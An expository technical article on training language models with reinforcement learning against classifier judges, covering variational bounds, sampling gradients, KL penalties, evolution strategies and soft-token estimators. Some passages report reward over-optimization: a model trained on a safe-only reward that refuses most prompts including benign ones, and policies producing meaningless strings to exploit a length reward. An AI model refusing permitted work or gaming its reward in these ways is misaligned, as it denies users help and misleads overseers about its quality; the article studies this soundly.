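# Whether smooth reward surrogates keep the best outputs when language models are trained against classifier judges

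## The judge, the policy and the bound

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring the text it produces and adjusting the model so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. This score, called the reward, often comes from a second model. A classifier judge is a model that labels a finished output, for example as "safe" or "unsafe", or gives it a numerical score. Developers use these judges mainly as filters between a chatbot and its users, and some also use them as a source of reward.

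Neural networks learn by following gradients, but a judge's verdict on a piece of text has no gradient. Training therefore maximises a smooth stand-in, or surrogate, usually the average reward of the outputs the model samples. Whether the surrogate favours the same outputs as the judge depends on how the developer sets up training.

### From logits to a policy

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, the network computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

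The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens in place. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) states this rule, which written out token by token is

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\; \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_H \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{H-1}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an output of $H$ tokens and $\theta$ stands for all the network's parameters. The policy is this distribution over complete outputs for a given prompt. A small change in $\theta$ changes every logit slightly, and so changes the probability of every output slightly.

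Reinforcement learning developed around problems with many successive decisions and rewards along the way. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that language-model training is usually simpler, with the whole output treated as one action that earns one reward and doesn't affect which prompt comes next.

### What the judge returns

Judges differ in the form of their answers. The safety classifier in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) writes one of three labels: safe, controversial or unsafe. The judge in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) computes two logits, one for each class, without generating any text, and a softmax over the pair gives the probability that a response is unsafe. A developer turns a probability into a verdict by picking a threshold; *PGuard* (2026) uses separate thresholds for different categories of harm. A less common design, in *Safety Reconstructed*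 (2026), compares how well a model can reconstruct the text on the assumption that it is safe with how well it can do so on the assumption that it is unsafe.

For training, all of these reduce to a function $r(x,y)$ that assigns a number to each prompt and output. In one experiment, the Qwen Team gave a reward of 1 when the judge labelled both the model's reasoning and its final answer safe, and 0 otherwise, so a "controversial" label received 0. Some judges give slightly different scores when they score the same text twice, in which case $r(x,y)$ can stand for the judge's mean score. *Learning to Present* (2026), which trains a model to make slides, avoids this variation by storing the judge's score for each text and reusing it.

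### Why the reward has no derivative

A derivative measures how much a function changes when its input changes by a tiny amount, but text cannot change by a tiny amount. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) faced this problem in *SeqGAN*, where they trained a text generator against a classifier that estimated whether a sequence was real or generated. The classifier's gradient can show how to adjust the values in a generated image slightly to make it look more realistic, but a slightly adjusted token probably won't match any entry in the vocabulary.

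The difficulty remains even if the judge returns a probability instead of a label. Its scores can take any value between 0 and 1, but the texts it scores are still discrete.

One might instead track the reward of the policy's most likely output as the parameters change. This reward stays constant until another output becomes the most likely, and then it jumps. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it gives an optimiser no direction.

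### The variational bound

Staines and Barber (2012), in *Variational Optimization*, describe a general way around this kind of obstacle. Take any function $f$, differentiable or not, and any probability distribution $p$ over its inputs. The maximum of $f$ is at least as large as the average of $f$ under $p$:

$$\max_x f(x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[f(x)].$$

The proof takes one line, and *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (2017) spells it out: replacing every value of $f$ by the maximum cannot lower the average, and the average of a constant is that constant. With the judge's reward as the function and the policy as the distribution, the inequality becomes

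$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;\leq\; \max_y r(x,y).$$

The quantity $J(\theta)$ is the expected reward. Suppose only three outputs are possible and the judge scores them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. A policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an expected reward of 0.46. If training moves the probabilities to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the expected reward rises to 0.80. It cannot exceed 0.9, and it equals 0.9 only if all the probability is on the best set, which is the set of outputs with the judge's highest reward. Staines and Barber note that reaching this bound requires a distribution flexible enough to concentrate on that set.

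The bound concerns only the best reward available. Staines and Barber point out in a footnote that it need not bound $f$ at any particular input. In the example, the first policy's average is 0.46, but half of its samples would earn only 0.2. The bound also applies to each prompt separately. Training averages over many prompts, so the corresponding upper bound is the average of each prompt's own maximum, and a policy can have a good overall average while doing badly on some prompts.

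### Why the average has a gradient

In the formula for $J(\theta)$, the rewards are fixed numbers. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, and they vary smoothly with it. The sum therefore has a derivative with respect to $\theta$, even though $r$ has none with respect to the text.

Staines and Barber illustrate this with a step function that equals 0 for negative $x$ and 1 otherwise. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. If $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and variance 1, the average of the step function is the probability that $x$ is not negative. This probability rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as $\theta$ increases, with slope $e^{-\theta^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$. For continuous inputs, the argument needs mild conditions that allow the derivative to move inside the integral. These conditions always hold for a language model with a maximum output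 length, because it has finitely many outputs.

In *Optimization by Variational Bounding* (2013), Staines and Barber describe the surrogate as the original objective blurred by the distribution. A wider distribution makes the surrogate smoother but takes it further from the original objective.

The remaining obstacle is size. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ different outputs of length 100, so nobody can compute the sum directly. The sampling gradient turns it into something that a computer can estimate:

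$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

$$= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

$$= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

The second line uses the identity $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$. The third line is an average over the policy's own outputs. To estimate it, the training program samples some outputs, gets a reward for each from the judge, multiplies each reward by the gradient of that output's log-probability and averages the results. It never differentiates the judge, so the judge can be a remote service that returns only a number, as in *Learning to Present*, where the reward is just a weight on the gradient.

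In a simple example, a policy has two outputs, and the judge gives output A a reward of 1 and output B a reward of 0. The policy's single parameter $\theta$ is the logit of A, and the logit of B stays at zero. The probability of A is then $p = e^\theta/(e^\theta + 1)$, and the expected reward is also $p$. Its slope with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.16 when $p = 0.2$.

The sampling method gives the same answer. The log-probability of A has slope $1-p = 0.8$, and the log-probability of B has slope $-p = -0.2$. One sample in five is A and contributes $1 \times 0.8 = 0.8$. The other four are B and each contribute $0 \times (-0.2) = 0$. The average is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$.

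The estimate is right on average, but the estimate from any single sample is far off. Lambert describes the usual remedy of subtracting a baseline, such as the mean reward, from every score. With a baseline of 0.2, a sample of A contributes 0.64 and a sample of B contributes 0.04. The average is still 0.16, and the variance falls from about 0.10 to about 0.06.

This estimator predates the bound. Williams (1992) introduced it as REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* and showed that its updates lie along the gradient of expected reward. Barber (2017) notes the resemblance to REINFORCE in *Evolutionary Optimization as a Variational Method*, and *Adversarial Variational Optimization of Non-Differentiable Simulators* (2017) makes the correspondence explicit, with $f$ as the reward and the distribution as the policy. The variational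 view also gives someone auditing a training run a fixed upper bound to compare the average reward against.

### Two operations called smoothing

Expected reward smooths the problem by averaging the judge's scores over actual outputs. People also use "smoothing" for a different operation, in which the judge scores a blend of outputs.

Tokens can be blended because a network first converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers, and lists of numbers can be mixed. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) describes soft tokens, which are mixtures of embeddings weighted by the model's probabilities. *ReGAN* (2018) mentions an earlier text-generation system whose classifier received the generator's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary instead of chosen tokens. Blending gives the judge an input that can change by tiny amounts, so gradients can flow through the judge to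 the policy.

Scoring a blend of token embeddings also loses the bound, because the blend can score higher than any text the policy could write. Suppose two tokens have embeddings 0 and 1, and the judge scores each of them 0.2 but returns 0.9 for an input of 0.5. A policy that picks each token half the time has an expected reward of 0.2, but the blend of the two tokens is 0.5, which scores 0.9. Training the judge only on real text does not rule this out. The average of the scores and the score of the average are guaranteed to be equal only if the judge is a linear function, and neural networks are not linear.

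Staines and Barber make the same distinction between their method and what they call relaxation, which enlarges the set of candidate solutions. The maximum over the larger set is at least as high as the maximum over the original one. This upper bound applies only to the maximum, so the score of a particular blend may be above or below the best real score. An auditor who reads a reward curve therefore has to know whether the judge received actual tokens. The straight-through estimator mixes the two approaches, scoring actual tokens but computing gradients as if they were soft tokens.

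### The KL penalty

Training usually starts from a capable model, and a policy that changes too much in pursuit of reward can lose abilities that it had before. Many developers therefore subtract a charge for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

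The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows quickly when the new policy favours outputs that the starting model rarely produced. If the starting model gives A and B probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 and training moves both to 0.5, the divergence is about 0.22. With the weight $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty subtracts about 0.022 from the reward. The penalty is never negative, so the penalised objective still cannot exceed the judge's highest reward, but the policy that maximises it generally gives some probability to outputs outside the best set. Lambert reports that most training from human feedback uses this penalty, while many developers who train models to reason turn it off.

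### Optimum, training and judge

When a reward curve levels off below the judge's maximum, the cause may be the surrogate or the training. The surrogate's optimum may not be the judge's best output, as happens with a KL penalty. The surrogate gap, which more training cannot close, is the highest reward of any output minus the expected reward at the surrogate's optimum.

Training may also fail to reach the surrogate's optimum, even if that optimum is the right one. In the two-output example, expected reward is highest when the policy always produces A. If A starts with a probability of 0.0001, the slope is also about 0.0001, and a batch of 1,000 samples has roughly a one-in-ten chance of containing A. A batch without A contains no reward, so the basic estimator leaves the policy unchanged.

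A curve that climbs all the way to the maximum rules out both problems for the prompts in training, but the output the judge scores highest may still be bad. Lambert calls training over-optimization when it improves a measured stand-in while the real goal first improves and then worsens. The Qwen Team's experiment shows how far a measured score can diverge from the real goal. The team trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with the safe-or-nothing reward described above, and tested it on 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. In the mode without written reasoning, the share of responses that a different, much larger model judged safe rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, and the share of refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. If the refusal figure covers the whole test set, the model refused at least 134 of the 210 benign prompts.

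The judge's safety labels were mostly right, since two other models also classified nearly all the responses as safe. The reward caused the problem by giving a refusal the same score as a safe and useful answer. When the team added a score for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing, refusals fell to 5.3% and 86.5% of responses were safe.

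## Checking that the policy can reach the best output

Without a KL penalty, the surrogate is the expected reward. If the policy can represent every distribution over outputs, the surrogate gap is zero. A gap appears when something stops the policy from concentrating on the best set, such as fixed-width noise or parameters shared across many prompts.

### When expected reward equals the maximum

Fix a prompt $x$ and let $M$ be the highest reward of any output. The probabilities sum to 1, so the shortfall in expected reward is

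$$M - J = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\big(M - r(x,y)\big).$$

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero. Any output that scores less than $M$ must then have probability zero. Expected reward therefore equals the maximum exactly when all the probability lies on the best set. How the policy divides its probability within that set makes no difference, so always writing the same best output gives the same expected reward as alternating between a thousand of them.

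Training rarely brings the shortfall to exactly zero, so an auditor needs a version for policies that are close to optimal. Suppose the runner-up, meaning the best output outside the best set, scores $D$ less than $M$. Every output outside the best set then adds at least $D$ times its probability to the sum, which gives

$$\Pr(\text{output outside the best set}) \;\leq\; \frac{M - J}{D}.$$

In the earlier example with rewards of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, training raised the expected reward to 0.80. The shortfall is 0.10 and $D$ is 0.3, so at most a third of the probability lies outside the best set, compared with the true figure of 0.2. The bound is exact only if every output outside the best set that the policy can produce scores the same as the runner-up.

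A pass/fail judge scores passing outputs 1 and failing outputs 0, so $D$ is 1. If at least one output can pass, the shortfall in expected reward equals the failure rate. For example, an expected reward of 0.97 means that 3% of samples fail.

The bound is much weaker for a judge with a finely graded score. The second-best score may be only 0.0001 below the best, and a shortfall $M-J$ of 0.01 then gives a bound of 100, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. An auditor can instead choose a tolerance $t$. By the same argument, the probability that an output scores at least $t$ below the maximum is at most $(M-J)/t$. For example, with a shortfall of 0.01, the probability that an output scores at least 0.1 below the maximum is at most 10%. If $M$ is unknown, the auditor can use the top of the judge's scale, but this may make the bound too pessimistic.

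The same reasoning limits how many prompts can have a high failure rate. If a pass/fail judge rejects 2% of samples on average, at most 4% of prompts can have a failure rate of 50% or more.

### Choosing each token independently

A language model samples each token based on the earlier ones. A simpler policy has separate probabilities for each position and samples every token independently. Sanokowski, Hochreiter and Lehner (2024), in *A Diffusion Model Framework for Unsupervised Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that such distributions cannot represent dependencies between positions. For example, if a policy of this kind sometimes produces AA and sometimes BB, it must also sometimes produce AB and BA.

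This limitation costs nothing at the global optimum. Hold the probabilities at every position except position $i$ fixed. The expected reward is then

$$J = \sum_a p_i(a)\, Q_i(a),$$

where $p_i(a)$ is the probability of token $a$ at position $i$ and $Q_i(a)$ is the expected reward when that position contains $a$. This is a weighted average, so moving all of the position's probability to the token with the largest $Q_i$ cannot lower it. Repeating the step at each position in turn leaves a policy that always writes one particular output, and that output's reward is at least as high as the expected reward at the start. Some independent policy therefore reaches $M$.

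For yes-or-no choices, the survey *Submodular Functions* (2009) calls this average the multilinear extension, because it is linear in each probability when the others stay fixed. It is not linear in all of them together, so it can have several peaks. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing Binary Optimization*, state the same equality for minimisation and warn that the averaged problem is generally still hard to solve.

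Two positions are enough to show this. Suppose the judge gives AA a reward of 1, BB a reward of 0.9, and AB and BA a reward of 0. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities of A at the first and second positions. Then

$$J = pq + 0.9\,(1-p)(1-q), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = 1.9\,q - 0.9.$$

Raising $p$ increases the expected reward only if $q$ is above $9/19$ (about 0.47), and the same holds with $p$ and $q$ swapped. When the policy always writes BB, both slopes are $-0.9$, so any small move towards A lowers the expected reward. BB is therefore a local maximum, and so is AA. If both positions start with the same probability $p$ of A, training leads to AA when $p$ starts above $9/19$ and to BB when it starts below. For example, a policy that starts at $p = 0.45$ ends with a reward of 0.9. The surrogate's highest point is still AA, so the surrogate gap is zero and the missing 0.1 is a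 failure of training.

The loss can be much larger. *Overlap Analysis of the Shortest Path Problem* (2025) gives an example with four two-way choices in which following the gradient leads to a value of 3, although the maximum is 5. *Gradient Methods for Submodular Maximization* (2017) constructs a family of problems in which one local maximum is barely more than half the optimum. Training can also stall before it reaches a local maximum. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the task is to divide a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. If each node is assigned by a fair coin flip, the gradient is exactly zero.

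Andriyash, Vahdat and Macready (2018) note in *Improved Gradient-Based Optimization over Discrete Distributions* that simple distributions typically collapse during training onto a single point, a local optimum. A policy that always gives the same answer may therefore not be giving the best one.

Ordinary language models can escape the two-position trap because the probabilities for the second token can depend on the first. A model that always writes BB can first raise the probability of A after an initial A, which leaves the expected reward unchanged because the model never starts with A. It can then shift the first token from B to A without the expected reward ever falling. With independent positions, every route from BB to AA crosses a point where $p + q = 1$, and the expected reward there is at most 0.475. However, the expected reward is constant along the first part of the language model's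 route, so the gradient may not lead the model along it.

### Policies that cannot fully concentrate

The proof that the policy can reach the maximum assumes that it can put all its probability on a best output. A softmax policy can only approach this, since finite logits give every output some probability. With two outputs, a logit gap of 5 leaves about 0.7% of the probability on the worse one, and a gap of 10 leaves about 0.005%. The expected reward gets closer to $M$ as the gap grows but never equals it.

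Small chances of error at each token compound over a long output. If only one 500-token output is best and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.999, it writes the whole output correctly 61% of the time. At 0.9999 per token, it does so 95% of the time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, reaching 0.9999 requires the correct token's logit to be about 21 above the others, assuming the others are all equal. A pass/fail judge usually accepts many different outputs, so a policy can pass reliably without being this certain of every token.

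A fixed limit on concentration is more serious, because it can change which output is optimal. Suppose a policy can put at most 0.7 of its probability on any one output, and the remaining 0.3 goes to that output's neighbours. One output scores 1, but its neighbours all score 0. On a plateau elsewhere, an output and all its neighbours score 0.8. The expected score is $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7$ when the policy concentrates on the isolated output and 0.8 when it concentrates on the plateau. The surrogate's optimum is therefore the plateau, and the surrogate gap is 0.2 however long training runs. The isolated output would be optimal only if its neighbours scored more than a third on average, or if the policy could put more than 0.8 of its probability on one output.

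Staines and Barber show the same effect in the lasso, a form of regression that adds a penalty proportional to the absolute size of each coefficient. The penalty has a sharp corner at zero, which pushes many coefficients to exactly zero. In their one-coefficient example, the task is to minimise

$$f(w) = 2w^2 - w + 4|w|,$$

and the best value of $w$ is 0. Their surrogate replaces $w$ with a normal distribution around a mean $\mu$ and minimises the average of $f$. The noise rounds off the corner, and the best $\mu$ is slightly above zero. From their formula for the derivative, the optimum is at about 0.14 when the noise has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1, and at about 0.03 when $\sigma$ is 0.1. No positive width puts it exactly at zero.

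The noise has little effect when the optimum is away from the corner. When Staines and Barber change the term $-w$ to $-7w$, the true optimum moves to 0.75, and the smoothed optimum is almost identical. A narrow distribution also keeps the error in the objective small. In this example, the error is at most $2\sigma^2 + 8\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 requires a width $\sigma$ of about 0.003.

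A distribution this narrow makes the surrogate nearly as hard to optimise as the original function. Staines and Barber therefore start with a wide distribution and shrink it during training. In their lasso experiments, they multiplied the variance by 0.9 at every step. On problems with 200 coefficients, their answers came within about 2 parts in $10^{15}$ of the best found by any of the seven methods they tested. Sanokowski and colleagues use a similar schedule for discrete problems, starting with a bonus for randomness and lowering it to zero. They report that this improves the solutions.

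### One set of parameters for many prompts

The tightness result applies to each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, write the usual training objective as a double average, first over a prompt's outputs and then over prompts:

$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[r(x,y)].$$

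This average reaches its upper limit only if a single $\theta$ puts the policy on the best set for every prompt at once.

A network may be too small to tell two prompts apart. Suppose output A scores 1 and output B scores 0 on the first prompt, while A scores 0 and B scores 0.8 on the second. If the network writes A with probability $p$ on both prompts and B otherwise, its average reward is $0.4 + 0.1p$, which is highest when it always writes A. That average is then 0.5, while the average of the two maxima is 0.9. The gap from the maximum is 0 on the first prompt and 0.8 on the second.

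Large models can tell most prompts apart, but training on one prompt still changes the model's behaviour on others. An auditor can test for this by training a copy of the model on a single low-scoring prompt. If the copy reaches the maximum score, the architecture can represent a best output, and the original low score comes from the shared parameters or from how the joint training went. If the copy fails, the result is ambiguous because its training may have got stuck.

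Ba and colleagues found that a model's average score can rise while it gets worse on some prompts. They trained models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They measured Pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, and Pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ answers is correct. In one experiment, they trained three models on school mathematics problems. GRPO raised Pass@1 on average, but in 15 of 18 comparisons the trained model did worse than the original on both Pass@16 and Pass@32.

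If a prompt's chance of success is $s$, its Pass@K is $1-(1-s)^K$, which rises whenever $s$ rises. A real fall in average Pass@K therefore means that correct answers became less likely on at least some prompts, even if the average chance of success rose. Many of these comparisons used prompts from outside the training set, so they don't show that the surrogate's optimum has a gap on the training prompts.

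### Sampling at a fixed temperature

Developers often divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. If the network's logits can grow without limit, a fixed temperature does not create a gap, because the network can cancel a temperature of 2, for example, by doubling its logits.

The temperature does matter when something limits the logits. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the top token's logit can be at most 10 above the others. The top token's probability then cannot exceed 18% at a temperature of 1, or 99.98% at a temperature of 0.5.

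Changing the temperature after training also changes the policy. A token with a logit 2 above the only alternative has a probability of 88% at temperature 1 and 98% at 0.5. An auditor comparing a training curve with the bound should therefore sample at the training temperature.

At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding). Each prompt then has a single output, so sampling no longer smooths the objective, and the randomness needed to smooth it has to come from another source.

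### Adding noise to the weights

Evolution strategies add the randomness to the model's parameters, or weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied this method to all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. At each step, their program makes 30 copies of the model and adds independent normal noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.001, to every weight in each copy. Each copy answers the training prompts by greedy decoding and receives a reward. The program then averages the 30 noise vectors, using positive coefficients for copies that scored above the group's mean and negative coefficients for copies that scored below it. It moves the original model a small distance in the direction of that average.

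The method raised Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy from 31.2% to 66.8% on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The best of the standard reinforcement learning methods that Qiu and colleagues tried reached 55.1%.

If $f(\theta)$ is the average reward of a model with weights $\theta$, the surrogate is

$$S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[f(\theta + \sigma z)\big] \;\leq\; \max_{\theta'} f(\theta'),$$

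where $\sigma$ is the width of the noise and $z$ is a list of independent normal values, one per weight, with mean 0 and variance 1.

This is the same variational bound, with weights instead of outputs as the input. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, note that the surrogate is smooth even for a pass/fail reward, and that its slope changes by at most $2/\sigma^2$ per unit of distance. But because $\sigma$ is fixed, the distribution can never concentrate on a single set of weights. As in the lasso example, the optimum may move away from a narrow peak, here towards weights whose neighbours also score well.

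Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, measured how much the noise lowers reward. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B for 500 steps on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown. Early in training, some of the noisy copies scored better than the original model. For most of the run, nearly all of them scored worse, yet the original kept improving. By the end of the Sudoku run, the copies' rewards were several standard deviations below the original's.

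Developers deploy the model without the noise, so the noisy copies' average reward can greatly understate how good the deployed model is. Scoring the unperturbed model too adds one evaluation per step, or about 3% with 30 copies.

A large difference between the copies and the original does not mean that the noise has moved the optimum. Dailey and colleagues approximate the reward near the current weights by a curved surface and find that noise lowers the average reward by $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(Q)$, where $\operatorname{tr}(Q)$ is the total downward curvature. If the curvature were the same everywhere, the noise would lower the whole surrogate by the same amount, and the best weights would stay the same. The optimum moves only if some good regions are more sharply curved than others, as in the lasso, where all the sharpness is at zero.

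Staines and Barber's remedy of shrinking the noise is harder to apply here. They could calculate the average exactly, whereas evolution strategies have to estimate it from a few dozen copies. Dailey and colleagues found that the reward jumps around even when the weights change very slightly. With a noise width of 0.0001 or 0.00025, more of the copies beat the original, but training made much less progress because these jumps obscured the useful differences. Very wide noise also worked badly. Some methods adapt the noise during training. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes earlier work that applied one of them, CMA-ES, to language models, but only to train a small set of values within an add-on to the model.

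Qiu and colleagues argue that preferring broad regions is an advantage, because weights that exploit a flaw in the reward usually do not have neighbours that score equally well. They tested this by rewarding a model only for matching the length of the shortest correct answer. GRPO with little or no KL penalty sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Evolution strategies reached similar rewards without a KL penalty and did not produce such strings in any reported run.

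The experiment covers one model and one kind of flaw, and the argument depends on the flaw being narrow. A model that refuses every request would probably keep refusing after a slight change to its weights. If the judge gives refusals the highest score, weight noise does little to prevent the model from learning to refuse everything.

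## Choosing how to compute the gradient

Even if the policy can reach the best output, training gets there only if its updates move the policy toward that output. Developers compute these updates in three main ways. The sampling gradient, derived earlier, uses only the judge's scores for actual outputs. Soft tokens and the straight-through estimator also use the judge's own gradient, which measures how its score would change if its input embeddings changed slightly. This gradient carries much more information than a score, but the changed embeddings don't correspond to any text, and following the gradient can lead training to a worse output.

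Suppose the policy writes a single token, A or B, and the judge scores A at 0.8 and B at 0.6. If $p$ is the probability of A, the expected reward is $0.6 + 0.2p$. Its slope with respect to $p$ is always $+0.2$, so training with the correct gradient always moves the policy towards A.

### The sampling gradient

This method weights the gradient of each sampled output's log-probability by the judge's score. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016) note in *The Concrete Distribution* that the scoring function need not be differentiable or even continuous. The method optimizes the expected reward directly, and its updates are unbiased, meaning correct on average. The variational bound also holds, because the judge scores only actual outputs.

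The drawback is noise. In the example with $p = 0.5$, a sample of A contributes $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ to the gradient of A's logit, and a sample of B contributes $0.6 \times (-0.5) = -0.3$. The average is 0.05, but the standard deviation is 0.35, seven times as large. Reducing the standard error to half the gradient takes about 200 samples.

Subtracting the mean reward of 0.7 from each score removes all the noise here, because both tokens then contribute 0.05. No baseline can remove all the noise for realistic outputs. A 500-token output receives one score, which the method applies to all 500 tokens without indicating which ones mattered. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) cites earlier work showing that the variance grows in proportion to the number of sampled dimensions.

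### Soft tokens through Gumbel-softmax

The Gumbel-softmax method, which Jang and colleagues and Maddison and colleagues introduced independently, replaces each sampled token with a random blend. For a token with logit $\ell_i$, its weight in the blend is

$$\tilde y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\ell_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\ell_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}, \qquad g_i = -\log(-\log u_i),$$

where each $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and $\tau$ is a temperature. The noise $g_i$ has a useful property: choosing the token with the largest $\ell_i + g_i$ is the same as sampling from the softmax probabilities. Gumbel-softmax keeps the noise but replaces the choice of a single token with a weighted average.

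The earlier vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. If the noise values are 0.1, 1.5 and $-0.3$, the sums are 2.1, 2.5 and $-0.3$, so ordinary sampling would choose the second token. At a temperature of 1, the weights are 0.39, 0.58 and 0.04. At 0.1, the second token has 98% of the weight, and at 10 the weights are nearly equal.

The program multiplies each token's embedding by its weight and adds up the results. It passes this sum, a soft token, to the judge and back to the policy, which uses it as context for the next position. Every step is differentiable, so the program can compute how each logit affects the judge's score. The judge must accept embeddings as input and have an embedding for every token in the policy's vocabulary.

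Temperature controls how closely the blends resemble actual tokens. If two tokens are equally likely, the larger of their two weights has a median of 0.63 at a temperature of 2, 0.75 at 1 and 0.90 at 0.5. At 0.1 the median is above 0.9999, so the judge usually receives something very close to an actual token.

Low temperatures make the gradient erratic. With the same two tokens and a temperature of 0.1, the slope of a token's weight with respect to its logit is usually below 0.0002, because one token is clearly ahead. When the two are nearly tied, it can reach 2.5. The average is about 0.25, which is correct, but it comes almost entirely from a few near-ties. Jang and colleagues therefore start with a high temperature and lower it during training, stopping above zero.

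### How a blend breaks the bound

Training with soft tokens maximizes the judge's average score over blends of tokens, which differs from the expected reward on text. The two objectives converge as the temperature approaches zero, but at any positive temperature the soft-token objective depends on how the judge scores inputs that are not text. Maddison and colleagues therefore describe the resulting gradients as biased for the original discrete problem.

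Suppose that in the one-token example, the judge scores a blend with weight $p$ on A as

$$s(p) = 0.6 + 0.2p + 4p(1-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1, so A and B keep their scores of 0.8 and 0.6. If the policy feeds the judge a blend weighted by its own probabilities, with no noise, training maximises $s(p)$, which peaks at about 1.26 when $p \approx 0.36$.

No actual output scores above 0.8, so the policy cannot write anything that reaches the blended score of 1.26. Sampling from the policy at this optimum gives an average reward of only 0.67. Rounding the blend to its most heavily weighted token gives B, the worse output. A policy that started with $p$ above 0.974 would move to A instead, because the blended score rises again close to $p = 1$.

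Adding Gumbel noise does not restore the bound. If A and B are equally likely, the expected reward is 0.70. At a temperature of 1, the weight on A is uniform between 0 and 1, and the average blended score is 1.03, above the maximum of 0.8. At a temperature of 0.1, the average falls to about 0.75, which is below the maximum but still above the expected reward.

Both papers that introduced the method warn about this loss in a related setting, the training of variational autoencoders. These models learn compressed codes for data by maximising a variational bound, which is a lower bound on the data's log-probability. Jang and colleagues note that their objective is no longer a variational bound when the samples are not discrete. Maddison and colleagues make the same point about replacing only the discrete samples with blends, and they change other terms in the objective to match.

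Soft tokens can still work well. Jang and colleagues trained a network to predict the bottom half of a handwritten digit from the top half, using 20 internal variables with ten possible values each. When tested with discrete samples, the network had an error score of 59.0 after training with Gumbel-softmax and 73.1 after training with the sampling gradient (lower is better). But the network that received the blends was also learning from them, whereas a classifier judge usually stays fixed while the policy trains, and has learned only from actual text.

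### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator gives the judge actual tokens but computes the gradient as if they were soft. In its Gumbel-softmax version, the program first computes the soft weights $\tilde y$ and picks the token with the largest weight, written as a vector $y_{\text{hard}}$ with a 1 for that token and 0 for all others. It then passes on

$$y_{\text{ST}} = y_{\text{hard}} - \mathrm{sg}(\tilde y) + \tilde y,$$

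where $\mathrm{sg}$ tells the program to treat its contents as a constant when differentiating. The two copies of $\tilde y$ cancel, so the judge receives $y_{\text{hard}}$. When the program computes the gradient, only the last term can vary, and the gradient flows through $\tilde y$. As Maddison and colleagues prove, the largest weight falls on each token with exactly the policy's probability, so the judge sees genuine samples at any temperature.

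The bound therefore holds for the recorded rewards, but the updates need not increase them. Suppose the judge now scores blends as

$$s(p) = 0.6 + 0.2p - 2p(1-p).$$

A and B again score 0.8 and 0.6, but mixtures score badly. A blend with 10% of A scores 0.44. At B, the slope towards A is $-1.8$, because adding a little of A lowers the score even though replacing B with A would raise it. At A, the slope in the same direction is $+2.2$. The plain straight-through estimator, which sends the gradient through the policy's probabilities without Gumbel noise, uses the slope at whichever token it samples. Its average gradient with respect to $p$ is

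$$(1-p)(-1.8) + p(2.2) = -1.8 + 4p.$$

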